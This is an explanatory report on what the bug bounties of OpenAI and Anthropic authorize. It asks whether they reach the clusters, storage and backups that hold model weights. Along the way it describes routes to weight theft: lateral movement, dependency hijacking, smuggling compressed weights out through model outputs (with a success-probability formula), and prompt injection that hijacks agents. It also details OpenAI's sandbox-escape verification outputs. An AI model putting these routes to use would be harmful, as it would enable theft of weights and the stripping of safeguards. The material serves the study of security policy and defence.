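# What the Public Bug Bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cover, and Whether They Reach the Systems That Hold Model Weights

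## What does a bug bounty permit, and where are model weights kept?

A bug bounty is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, provided they follow its written rules when looking for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all make such offers. Unlike most companies with bounties, they also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the danger that a thief could also remove the safeguards built in during training and pass the altered weights on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), possible thieves range from amateur hackers to nation-states.

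Whether a bounty hunter could ever test the protection around those files depends on what the rules authorize, and on where the files sit.

### From permission to payment

A bug bounty gives researchers permission to do work that could otherwise be a crime. US prosecutors pursue hacking mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told them not to charge good-faith security research, meaning access to a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. But legal experts pointed out at the time that defendants cannot use the policy in court and that it does not prevent civil suits, according to the news site Krebs on Security.

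So companies add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against research that follows their rules. GitHub, the code-hosting company, declares in its safe harbor that research consistent with its policy is "authorized" conduct under the 1986 act, and promises not to pursue accidental or good-faith violations. A program's scope is the set of systems and kinds of flaw that it authorizes outsiders to test or agrees to reward. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, tells its customers that adopting a safe harbor does not change their scope.

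A program's brief states its scope, exclusions and reward ranges. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, the rules of a rival platform, allow researchers to test only the systems that the brief lists as targets. All other systems are out of scope, even if the brief doesn't mention them.

A researcher who finds a suspected flaw submits a report through a form. The one described in Bugcrowd's *Reporting a Bug* has fields for a title, the affected target, the type of flaw, the steps that reproduce it and evidence such as a video. The report then goes through triage, which separates real flaws from mistakes and duplicates. Bugcrowd uses the word "triaged" inconsistently. One help page defines a triaged report as one that still needs validation, while *Assigning Submission Statuses* defines it as one that an engineer has already confirmed as valid and unique. An accepted report stays "unresolved"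 until the company fixes the flaw. A rejected report is labeled out of scope, not reproducible, not applicable or "informational", which can mean that the observation was correct but the company has decided to accept the risk.

Payment depends largely on severity, which the researcher does not set. Bugcrowd's standard rating list suggests a severity level, which may change after someone assesses the actual impact. Bugcrowd also suggests a market rate for the payment, which its customer can adjust. At Google, a panel decides the payment based on the severity and impact of the internal bugs that resulted from a report, and ignores the report's initial priority. A report initially marked P1 can therefore earn little, while one marked P4 can earn a substantial reward.

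### Other ways to let outsiders in

A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) offers a reporting channel and legal assurances, normally without payment. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, ordered federal agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, open it to the general public and extend it within two years to all their internet-facing systems. It did not require them to pay for reports. CISA noted that payment attracts people who would not otherwise look, but may also bring in more poor reports. Because a VDP normally doesn't pay, companies can give it a wider scope than a bounty. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* contrasts the broad asset lists of VDPs with the set targets and reward tiers of bounties.

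A private bounty pays like a public one but admits only researchers whom the company has invited. The rules in Bugcrowd's *Reviewing Bounty Briefs* forbid invitees from mentioning a private program, even to a fellow researcher outside it. So even if no public program covers a system, a private one might, and a study of published documents could miss it.

In a penetration test, a company hires testers to attack agreed targets and pays them for the work rather than for each flaw they find. The test can start from inside the network, and HackerOne's *Bug Product* lists the lack of internal testing among the drawbacks of bounties. Bozdemir writes in *What Is the Difference Between Pentesting and Bug Bounty?* that once testers are in, they see how deep they can get. HackerOne sells both services, so its comparisons are partly marketing. Still, the difference matters a great deal for model weights,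 because they are kept deep inside the network and a bounty hunter usually reports the first way in without going further.

### Three meanings of "in scope"

"In scope" can mean that a researcher may test a system, that the company will accept a report about it, or that the company will pay for the report. All three often apply together, but any of them can be missing.

A company can invite bug reports about a system without offering to pay for them. According to HackerOne's *Defining Scope*, the company sets "Eligibility for Submission" and "Eligibility for Bounty" separately for each asset. It can also cap the severity rating of flaws in an asset. Stanford's program accepts and acts on even out-of-scope submissions, but pays no bounty for them.

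Programs just as commonly accept reports about systems they do not permit researchers to test. If a researcher is testing a permitted website and it exposes data from a server that the brief does not list, CISA treats this as a reportable flaw and the researcher as acting in good faith, using an example from a Carnegie Mellon University team. It would not consider someone who deliberately set out to test the unlisted server to be acting in good faith. Anderson's *In-scope or out-of-scope?* similarly advises researchers on the European platform Intigriti to report the accident, expect no money and not knowingly keep testing. Bugcrowd, by contrast, deducts a point for a report against a target that the brief lists as out of scope, and researchers who repeatedly test outside the scope can lose their access.

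A company's offer to pay for reports of leaked credentials does not authorize anyone to break into the system that stores them.

### Where the weights sit

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. It identified 38 attack vectors and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Later work gives more detail on where weights are kept at each stage of their lifecycle.

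A model's weights first take shape in a training cluster, a large group of linked accelerator chips. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the weights at this stage as short-lived, constantly changing, and confined to a small number of tightly managed clusters. From time to time the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, and more copies are made from it. *AI/ML Model Cards in Edge AI Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) traces the steps for small models that run near the user, but the same steps apply to larger models. Developers save a model any number of times to a file system or a cloud store, package a saved copy for deployment, and start a server from the package.

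Backups also contain copies of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how an intruder might take an encrypted backup first and then need to smuggle out only the small key that unlocks it. The machines that manage keys therefore need as much protection as the ones that run the model.

Evaluation and build systems come next, and their work is easier to see in a small project than in a frontier laboratory. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) documents speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. Before a release, the developers pick the checkpoint with the lowest error, run a full evaluation, compare the result with the current best model, export a self-contained archive and copy it to a storage volume. Most of these steps require a machine that can read the weights.

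The list is longer at a large laboratory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) as work that needs direct access. The draft would confine all of this work to sealed "Weight Enclaves" that run only tested and signed code. It is a proposal for the end of the decade and does not describe any current data center. But its list of systems is probably realistic, because senior security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

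Once the model is in service, an inference server loads the weights into its accelerators' memory at startup and keeps them there while it answers requests. Jain and colleagues consider this stage high-risk because the weights no longer change, there are many copies, and the copies often sit on rented hardware. The laboratory controls the software, but the cloud company owns the servers, cabling and network, except in the case of Google, which is itself a cloud company. Some chips offer confidential computing, a hardware feature that locks out the host's own software, but Jain and colleagues say even these chips hold the weights unencrypted in memory. The researchers are presenting their own defense, so they have reason to stress the danger.

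Staff laptops matter even if they hold no weights, because the accounts on them may give access to the systems that do. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five levels of vetting and requiring two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. For models that are used only inside the company, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists insiders among the main threats, and judges that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

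The table uses CISA's definition to decide which of these places in a generic laboratory face the internet. A system is internet-accessible if it has a public address, even by mistake. A machine that staff reach through a virtual private network (VPN) does not count, but the VPN gateway does. Any particular company may have arranged things differently.

| Place | Does it face the internet? | Usual way in |
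|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | No | Internal network, staff and service accounts |
| Checkpoint storage and backups | Normally no, though a private store on a hosting platform can have a public address | Access tokens, decryption keys |
| Evaluation and build systems | No, unless someone exposes one by accident | Staff accounts, automated jobs |
| Inference servers | Only through the public service in front of them | Requests passed on by that service, administrators' accounts |
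| Staff accounts and devices | Partly: sign-in pages and VPN gateways do | Passwords, login sessions, the device itself |
| Outside cloud hosts | Customer sign-in pages do, the hardware does not | Customer accounts, the host's staff, neighboring customers' machines |

### Four areas of testing

Bounty rules do not follow this map, and what they cover is easier to sort into four areas. Web applications are the sites and apps that people use directly, with their logins, billing pages and stored conversations. An API, or application programming interface, is an address to which other programs send requests, such as a question for a model. Model behavior is what the model produces in reply, including its reply to a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Internal infrastructure is whatever outsiders cannot reach directly, such as private networks, build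 systems, storage and staff tools. The machines, storage, networks and accounts through which someone could reach a usable copy of the weights make up the weight infrastructure, most of which is internal.

The platforms also treat model behavior separately. HackerOne has one safe harbor for web applications, APIs, infrastructure and software and another for research on how AI systems behave, and a company may adopt either alone. HackerOne's *Asset Types* lists "AI Model" separately from domains and ranges of network addresses. Permission to jailbreak a model therefore does not cover attacks on the server that runs it.

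### How a flaw in a public application can matter

A public application can be a step toward the weights even if it doesn't store them, because it often holds credentials for the other systems it talks to. An intruder who takes over the application can read those credentials and use them to sign in to one of those systems, a technique called lateral movement, then look there for credentials that give more access.

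The Kenyan-language project's public application, for example, contains no model file and no secret credentials for the model host, the database or the private model store. It deliberately exposes one database key, which is safe to publish because the database checks what each user may see. The inference service loads the model from a private volume and returns neither the file nor its location. Someone who took over the website would therefore find little there that leads to the model. If a developer had left a storage token in the application, an ordinary web flaw might have been enough to reach the model.

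*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a firm with a well-engineered API, including authentication, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but comparatively exposed training infrastructure, weight storage and code repositories. If an attacker steals the weights, the limits on the API no longer protect anything. Outsiders would learn little about the risk of such a theft from a clean record in a bug bounty for the API.

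The public service can also be the way out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, imagine an intruder who already controls a model server and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers to fake customer accounts. The theft then takes

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s) days,

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N the number of accounts that the thief controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 1 percent. A theft that takes 100 days then succeeds about 37 percent of the time. Compress the weights sixteenfold and it takes about six days and succeeds about 94 percent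 of the time.

Brown and colleagues report compressing a small model of 1.5 billion parameters sixteenfold, with a 1.6 percent loss of accuracy on a standard test after some retraining. They suggest that larger models would shrink further, but they base this mostly on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a working model. They do not address how the intruder got onto the server.

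## What may outside researchers test at OpenAI?

OpenAI pays outside researchers through three programs. The Security Bug Bounty, which opened in April 2023, covers conventional flaws in its software and services. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers ways to abuse its AI products. A private program pays invited researchers who get past the biology safeguards on its models. Published accounts of these programs do not name the clusters or storage that hold model weights as targets. But the security program's rules mention weights once, and a few other terms are vague and might cover more than they seem to.

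### The six target groups

OpenAI launched its Security Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* lists six groups of targets, each with its own reward tiers. Security Affairs' *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program* and TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* add details about some of them.

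| Target group | What it covered at launch |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The chatbot, including its paid version, logins, subscriptions, OpenAI's own plugins and plugins that users create themselves, but not plugins by other people |
| API | The service through which other programs send requests to the models |
| Third-party corporate targets | Confidential OpenAI information exposed through outside services such as Google Workspace, Trello, Jira, Salesforce and Stripe |
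| API keys | Exposure of the secret strings that give customers access to the API |
| OpenAI Research Org | No description in the launch coverage |
| Other OpenAI targets | Other assets belonging to OpenAI |

The name "OpenAI Research Org" comes closest to the systems where OpenAI trains and stores its models. TechRadar doesn't describe it, and neither Security Affairs nor TechTarget mentions it. It could mean research servers, or it could mean the research division's public websites, code or accounts. The second reading seems more likely, because The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* describes the whole program as a search for flaws in OpenAI's public-facing technology.

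The Record's examples of that technology are cloud resources, plugins and connections to third-party services. Cloud resources may be the most important for model weights. A researcher who found a store of weights accidentally exposed to the internet could plausibly report it as a flaw in a cloud resource. But that would not give the researcher permission to look for a way into storage on OpenAI's internal network.

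More than 4,500 researchers had signed up for OpenAI's program. By mid-June 2023 it had accepted 50 vulnerabilities and paid an average of about $786 for each. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, told The Record that OpenAI had a small attack surface on the internet compared with older companies, but "a ton of stuff behind the scenes, on AI and the data side". He thought it made sense that a company with so few internet-facing systems might not pay many bounties. The low count is therefore weak evidence about the security of the internal systems that hold the weights.

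At launch, the program also excluded attacks with stolen or leaked credentials, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and flaws in dormant open-source projects, according to TechTarget. Staff accounts are one of the usual ways into training clusters and weight storage, so a real thief would probably try to steal a password or deceive an employee, neither of which a bounty hunter may do.

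This also limits what a researcher can do with a finding in the third-party group. Suppose an OpenAI employee makes a Trello board public by mistake, and the board contains a password for an internal system. The researcher can report the board but can't use the password to see what it opens.

API keys are less useful to a weight thief because they let customers use a model but not access its files. The Record notes that researchers have to report the misuse of keys through a separate form, not through Bugcrowd.

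### Model behavior and the code sandbox

OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd, in a copy from November 2025, put the content of prompts and responses out of scope. OpenAI says model safety problems are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly, and often need substantial research. It asks people to report jailbreaks through a separate form and offers no reward for them. It also excludes hallucinations, including responses that only appear to reveal secrets. A string that looks like an internal password, for example, may be a hallucination.

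The one exception is that a prompt or response can earn a reward if it has a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of an in-scope service. For example, a prompt that made ChatGPT show one user's saved conversations to another would presumably qualify. The rules forbid interacting with other people's accounts without OpenAI's authorization, but a researcher could demonstrate the problem with two accounts of their own.

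OpenAI treats code execution similarly. ChatGPT can write and run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code away from everything else on the machine. OpenAI intends customers to run their own programs there, so doing so is not a flaw, but escaping the sandbox would be. The sandbox runs on OpenAI's systems, and an intruder who escaped might be able to reach other machines.

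OpenAI tells researchers how to check whether they have escaped the sandbox. A report must include the output of `uname -a`, a command that prints details of the operating system. If the researcher is still inside the sandbox, the output shows Linux version 4.4.0 with a build date of January 10, 2016. In that case, `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, also returns "sandbox", and `ps`, which lists running programs, shows no other user.

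Different results would not prove an escape, because a model can also generate fake output for a command that never ran. OpenAI separately excludes cases where a model only simulates a computer. The researcher would need to show that the code actually ran somewhere it shouldn't have.

Even a real escape from the sandbox might not lead to the weights. The rules don't describe what lies outside it, and OpenAI may well keep the machines that run the sandbox apart from the servers that run its models. The researcher would also have to stop and report the flaw if it exposed confidential OpenAI data.

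### The sentence about model weights

Model weights appear only once in the rules, just after these exclusions. In "some very limited cases", OpenAI may reward academic work on topics such as model safety, training data and "the disclosure of model weights". It asks researchers to email their papers to its disclosure address.

Under this narrow offer, OpenAI asks for a research paper instead of a bug report, names no amount and doesn't promise to pay. It also doesn't define "disclosure". The sentence appears in the rules' section on models, so OpenAI probably meant research on what a model's answers reveal. One example is model extraction, in which researchers infer a model's parameters from its responses without entering the server that stores the parameters. Outsiders have done this for a small part of some OpenAI models.

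The offer does not permit anyone to test weight storage. The same rules limit researchers to in-scope systems and forbid them to access confidential OpenAI data, which surely includes unpublished weights. If someone broke into a storage server and wrote a paper about it, OpenAI could choose to reward the paper, but it would not have authorized the break-in, and the researcher could not rely on its safe harbor.

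Someone who inferred parameters from ordinary API requests would have a better case, because OpenAI extends its safe harbor to research on model issues that follows its policy. But the recovered parameters are confidential, and the rules don't specify how the ban on accessing confidential data applies to a researcher who calculated that data from API responses. It would be sensible to ask OpenAI before starting.

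OpenAI's security contact file also lists the email address as an alternative to the Bugcrowd page, so someone who accidentally finds exposed weights can write to the company directly.

The public might never hear about such a report. Under the November 2025 text, researchers must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. When the program launched, TechTarget reported that researchers could not publicly disclose the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told TechTarget that the requirement was "shortsighted" and that the public should know about any risks OpenAI chose not to fix. The Record reported that OpenAI was not publishing information about the reports it received. So a researcher may already have reported a flaw close to the weights without the public knowing.

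### The $20,000 and $100,000 ceilings

The November 2025 copy of the rules lists ordinary rewards of $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability and a maximum of $20,000. But OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), published on March 26 of that year, had already announced an increase in the maximum for exceptional critical findings from $20,000 to $100,000.

The announcement is better evidence than the copy. The copy's amounts and its wording on model safety match what TechTarget reported in April 2023, so it probably preserves text from the launch. Quinn, reporting on the Safety Bug Bounty in 2026, also gives $100,000 as the Security Bug Bounty's maximum. OpenAI may also have changed other terms since the launch, so the copy is not a reliable guide to every current rule.

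The 2023 range may still have applied to ordinary findings after the 2025 increase, which seems to have raised rewards only for exceptional ones. When OpenAI raised its rewards again in November 2026, it gave the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the old reward for this was $6,500, the top of the 2023 range.

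In the March 2025 announcement, OpenAI said the bounty covered flaws in its "infrastructure and products". "Infrastructure" could include training clusters, but this one-line description is not a list of targets. OpenAI said it had separately hired the firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments.

OpenAI's bonuses at the time give a better idea of what it wanted bounty hunters to find. Until April 30, 2025, it paid extra for access-control flaws, as HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports. A typical example is the insecure direct object reference, where a user changes an identifier in a request and gets someone else's record. These flaws mostly threaten customers' data. The program had by then rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000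 Max*.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public program, for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Staff from both programs sort the reports and may move them between the two. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the new program follows the security program's rules, with some additions. It pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems if the report also recommends clear steps to address them.

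Much of the program concerns agents, AI products that take actions on a user's behalf, such as the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex. An attacker can try to control an agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. To qualify, an attack must work at least 50 percent of the time, hijacking a victim's agent and making it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information.

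Models can respond differently to the same input, so the 50 percent rule helps to screen out flukes. But it also excludes some attacks that could do real damage. Suppose that an injection works only one time in twenty, and that twenty agents read the page independently. The chance that it hijacks at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or about 64 percent.

An attacker who can show a page to thousands of agents doesn't need a high success rate. OpenAI may still reward flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix, so a report of such an attack might have some chance of a reward.

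Researchers can also report an agent that performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's website at scale or does something else likely to cause material harm. The program covers risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Researchers who test these connections must follow the terms of the other companies involved.

Another category, account and platform integrity, includes ways to bypass controls against automation, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a ban. Better account controls would slow the theft through fake customers that Brown and colleagues imagine, but they would not keep the intruder off the model server. If a flaw lets users reach data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the Security Bug Bounty.

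The category closest to weights is "OpenAI Proprietary Information". It covers model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, and vulnerabilities that expose "other OpenAI proprietary information". Unpublished weights are proprietary, so on a literal reading, a flaw that exposed them would qualify.

But this category describes what a researcher might find, and doesn't add any systems to the list that researchers may test. The program follows the security rules, so the limits on targets and confidential data presumably apply here too. A researcher who noticed, while testing Codex within the rules, that it could read a directory of model files could report this, but the category doesn't give anyone permission to go looking for the storage server.

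OpenAI would probably move a report of exposed weights from the safety program to the security program, which handles access to data beyond a user's permissions and pays much higher rewards. Model extraction might fit the safety program better, because it exposes proprietary information without a break-in. OpenAI has not explained whether it would treat a successful extraction as a safety report, a security flaw or academic research to be sent to its disclosure address.

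### Invited biology testing

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty but pays for some of them in private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all of the program's ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first team to do this with several prompts could earn $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and limited testing to the model in the desktop version of Codex.

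On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned these campaigns into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement. From July 28, the only model in scope was GPT-5.6. OpenAI's website had the same terms on October 29 (OpenAI, 2026). These researchers have permission that the public lacks, but only to send prompts to a finished model, which gives them no more access to the files that hold its weights.

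### The rewards of November 2026

OpenAI raised its security rewards on November 2, 2026, after security incidents at the company between July and September. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API platform, can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000 before bonuses.

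The figure of $172,000 comes from multiplying the bonuses together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The example also assumes that the researcher has reached the highest of five loyalty levels. The total is $171,925, so the loyalty multiplier must be 1.15 as well:

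$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

In OpenAI's other example, the reward for the one-click account takeover rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 with the same multipliers applied and every bonus at its maximum. The new reward is about 4.6 times the old one without the bonuses and almost eight times with them. Both examples are illustrations, not actual payments. Punto Informatico considers the earlier rewards low by industry standards, and mentions that Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

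The new rates probably add little to the reward for finding a flaw that exposes weights. OpenAI would presumably treat such a flaw as exceptional, and the base reward for exceptional findings has not changed since March 2025. The largest bonus goes to flaws in recent features, and OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for testing newly launched ones. These bonuses encourage researchers to look at new products rather than at storage and training systems, which OpenAI does not launch to the public.

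Help Net Security reports no new targets and does not mention "OpenAI Research Org". OpenAI announced more outside testing at the same time, but through a partnership with the startup Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will work with OpenAI's teams to find weaknesses in OpenAI's defenses.

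## What may outside researchers test at Anthropic?

Anthropic runs two bounties through HackerOne. One opened to the public in May 2026 and pays for flaws in Anthropic's systems and software. The other pays invited researchers for jailbreaks. Neither set of rules mentions model weights. The public bounty covers "infrastructure", but its rules don't specify which parts of Anthropic's network that includes.

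### From an unpaid program to a public bounty

Anthropic began on HackerOne with an unpaid vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), whose earliest rules date from August 6, 2024. The rules applied to "any digital assets" that Anthropic owned, operated or maintained. Read literally, that included training clusters and checkpoint storage, but the text was probably a template that nobody had adapted, because it gave the company's name as "Anthropic (VDP)".

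Four weeks later, on September 3, Anthropic replaced these rules with a longer policy that covered only internet-facing systems and excluded anything under another company's control. Anthropic had called research that followed the August rules "authorized conduct", but now it promised only not to pursue legal action, and it reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith. HackerOne's record shows that the VDP also had the platform's "gold standard" safe harbor from then on. The safe harbor field is blank in the public bounty's record, which could mean that Anthropic hasn't adopted this safe harbor for the bounty or that nobody filled in the field.

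Before 2026, researchers apparently needed an invitation to earn money for reporting security flaws. In an earlier version of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, Anthropic described "private bug bounty programs" on HackerOne for both its models and its security. The private security program may have covered systems that the VDP did not.

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic posted the rules of its public bounty. About fourteen minutes later, it closed the VDP to new reports and directed researchers to the bounty. It kept its Responsible Disclosure Policy, which has nearly the same terms as the old VDP. Anthropic still named this policy as the applicable one in a June 2026 copy of its security contact file, and listed it alongside the bounties on July 23. The policy and the bounty rules therefore both describe what outsiders may test, but they differ on the point that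 matters most for model weights.

### "Infrastructure" and "internet-facing" systems

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on February 14, 2025, covers "all internet-facing information systems, applications, or websites" that Anthropic owns, operates or controls. This leaves out a training cluster on a private network and a checkpoint store that staff reach through a VPN. If an employee accidentally gave the store a public address, the policy would seem to cover it, and misconfigurations come first in its list of flaws.

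Even an exposed store might not qualify if it were in a rented cloud account. Anthropic excludes systems that a third party, including a service provider, owns, operates or controls. In a rented account, Anthropic controls the settings but the cloud company owns the machines, so the store meets the criteria for both inclusion and exclusion. Anthropic presumably wants to hear about its own mistakes and leave its suppliers' mistakes to the suppliers, but the policy doesn't make that distinction.

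The bounty rules have no such limits. Anthropic writes in them that the program "is focused on identifying vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code", without restricting this to systems that face the internet. The guidelines for researchers refer to testing "Anthropic's systems" without defining the term. A training cluster and the storage that holds its checkpoints are both infrastructure in any ordinary sense.

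Still, the sentence probably doesn't authorize anyone to test them. It introduces a passage about jailbreaks, to make clear that the program pays for ordinary security flaws and not for harmful answers. Companies on HackerOne normally list their targets separately, so it would be odd for Anthropic to authorize tests of a training cluster through a general phrase in the rules. The older policy is also evidence against authorization. Anthropic uses the same HackerOne form for reports under that policy and under the bounty, and neither text determines which prevails if they conflict.

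A researcher who relied on the broader reading would be taking a serious risk. Anthropic's bounty rules offer safe harbor to people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Someone who had entered a training cluster could argue that it was part of the "infrastructure", but Anthropic would decide whether to accept the argument. It would be much safer to write first to the bounty email address that Anthropic provides for such questions.

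Anthropic could remove the doubt with one sentence. GitHub, for example, lists the domains in its bounty and adds that any GitHub-owned domain not on the list is out of scope, ineligible for rewards and outside its legal safe harbor. A similar sentence from Anthropic would probably confirm the narrow reading, but researchers would at least know what they may test.

The rules also make it hard to earn a reward for a weakness that a researcher suspects but can't test, because Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with every submission. For example, a researcher might infer from a conference talk that Anthropic's checkpoint storage may have a weak point. The researcher could email a warning, but would have to test the storage to prove it, which the rules probably don't permit.

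### Core and non-core assets

Anthropic divides the bounty's assets into core and non-core. The rules of May 7, 2026, don't name the core assets or list rewards by severity, and HackerOne keeps the asset list separately. The rules alone don't show whether any listed asset is a training or storage system, but they contain no sign of one. The only amounts they give are two discretionary payments of $100, one for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation and one for flaws that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination.

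The rules name one product, Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It normally asks permission before it runs a command. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a general fix for bypasses of this check, and warned researchers that it would probably close new bypass reports as duplicates. These flaws mostly endanger customers. But if the user were an Anthropic engineer whose laptop held credentials for a training cluster, a malicious command could start an attack on the weights.

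The part of the rules that comes closest to internal systems covers GitHub Actions, which are automated jobs that run when, for example, a developer changes code. These jobs often hold credentials for publishing software or signing in to cloud accounts. An attacker who gets a job to run malicious code may be able to take those credentials. Anthropic treats a flaw in the jobs of an in-scope code repository as non-core unless the researcher can show that it affects a core asset.

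The impact of a flaw can be difficult to show. Anthropic lets researchers combine several flaws in one report to demonstrate their impact, but forbids them to exploit a flaw further than they need to prove that it exists. If a job exposed a token that gave access to a store of checkpoints, the researcher might never learn what the token could reach, and would have to rely on Anthropic to recognize how serious the flaw was.

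Anthropic also treats a product or feature in beta or research preview as non-core for its first month. OpenAI, by contrast, pays its largest bonus for flaws in recent features. Anthropic's rule gives researchers less reason to rush to new products, but it doesn't necessarily steer them toward the systems behind those products.

### What the exclusions leave untested

The bounty rules of May 7, 2026, and the Responsible Disclosure Policy both exclude a long list of flaws. Some exclusions, such as missing flags on browser cookies, have little to do with weights, but others cover the methods a capable thief would be most likely to use. The first six rows of the table are in both documents, and the last is only in the policy.

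| Exclusion | Route to the weights that it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Compromises involving an insider | An employee with access copies a checkpoint or lets an outsider in |
| Physical compromise or intrusion | Someone enters an office or data center and removes a drive or connects a device to the network |
| Social engineering | A phone call or fake sign-in page gets an employee to hand over a password or login session |
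| Account takeovers | Someone guesses an employee's password or takes over a service account |
| Dependency hijacking | A build or training machine installs an outside software package that contains malicious code |
| Widely publicized zero-days with no patch or a patch less than 30 days old | Someone uses a newly announced flaw to enter a gateway or server before Anthropic has fixed it |
| Third-party systems | Someone goes through a cloud company, software supplier or contractor |

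Anthropic's bounty rules formally exclude these flaws only "from rewards", subject to its discretion, so it could still choose to pay for one. But it separately forbids researchers to deceive its staff or attack accounts that aren't their own, whatever they hope to find. It also generally bans illegal or harmful activities, which would rule out breaking into a building.

Insiders are a particular concern because they don't need to break in. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it protects its models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. Two-party controls are supposed to stop an employee from acting alone. A bounty hunter can't find out whether an administrator could get around them, or how much two employees working together could take.

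Dependency hijacking, which may be the most direct remote route to the systems that hold model weights, may go untested. Companies build their software from many packages that other people maintain. An attacker can take over one of these packages, or publish a malicious one under a name that the company uses only internally. If a company machine downloads it, the attacker's code runs inside the network without passing through a public website. This could happen on a build machine that prepares software for a training cluster.

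There are good reasons not to invite this kind of test. Even a package that only reported its own installation might end up on other companies' computers. But without an invitation, outsiders have little incentive to check whether Anthropic's machines would install a package they shouldn't.

Anthropic's bounty rules are less clear about zero-days because they contain two time limits. The term usually means a flaw that attackers can use before a patch is available, but Anthropic also applies it to recently patched flaws. Anthropic decides case by case on public zero-days that have had a patch for less than seven days, but its list of exclusions rules out widely publicized ones for 30 days. Suppose the maker of a VPN gateway releases a patch for a widely publicized flaw on June 1. A report on June 15 could earn a normal reward under the first rule, but under the second, reports would earn nothing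 until July 1 unless Anthropic made an exception.

The 30-day rule gives researchers little reason to check Anthropic's systems in the first days after a flaw is announced, when a thief would most want to attack them. But paying for reports that early could bring Anthropic dozens of reports of the same flaw, which it was already fixing. An outside test would be most useful on a machine that Anthropic had forgotten it owned, and the rule allows for that after 30 days.

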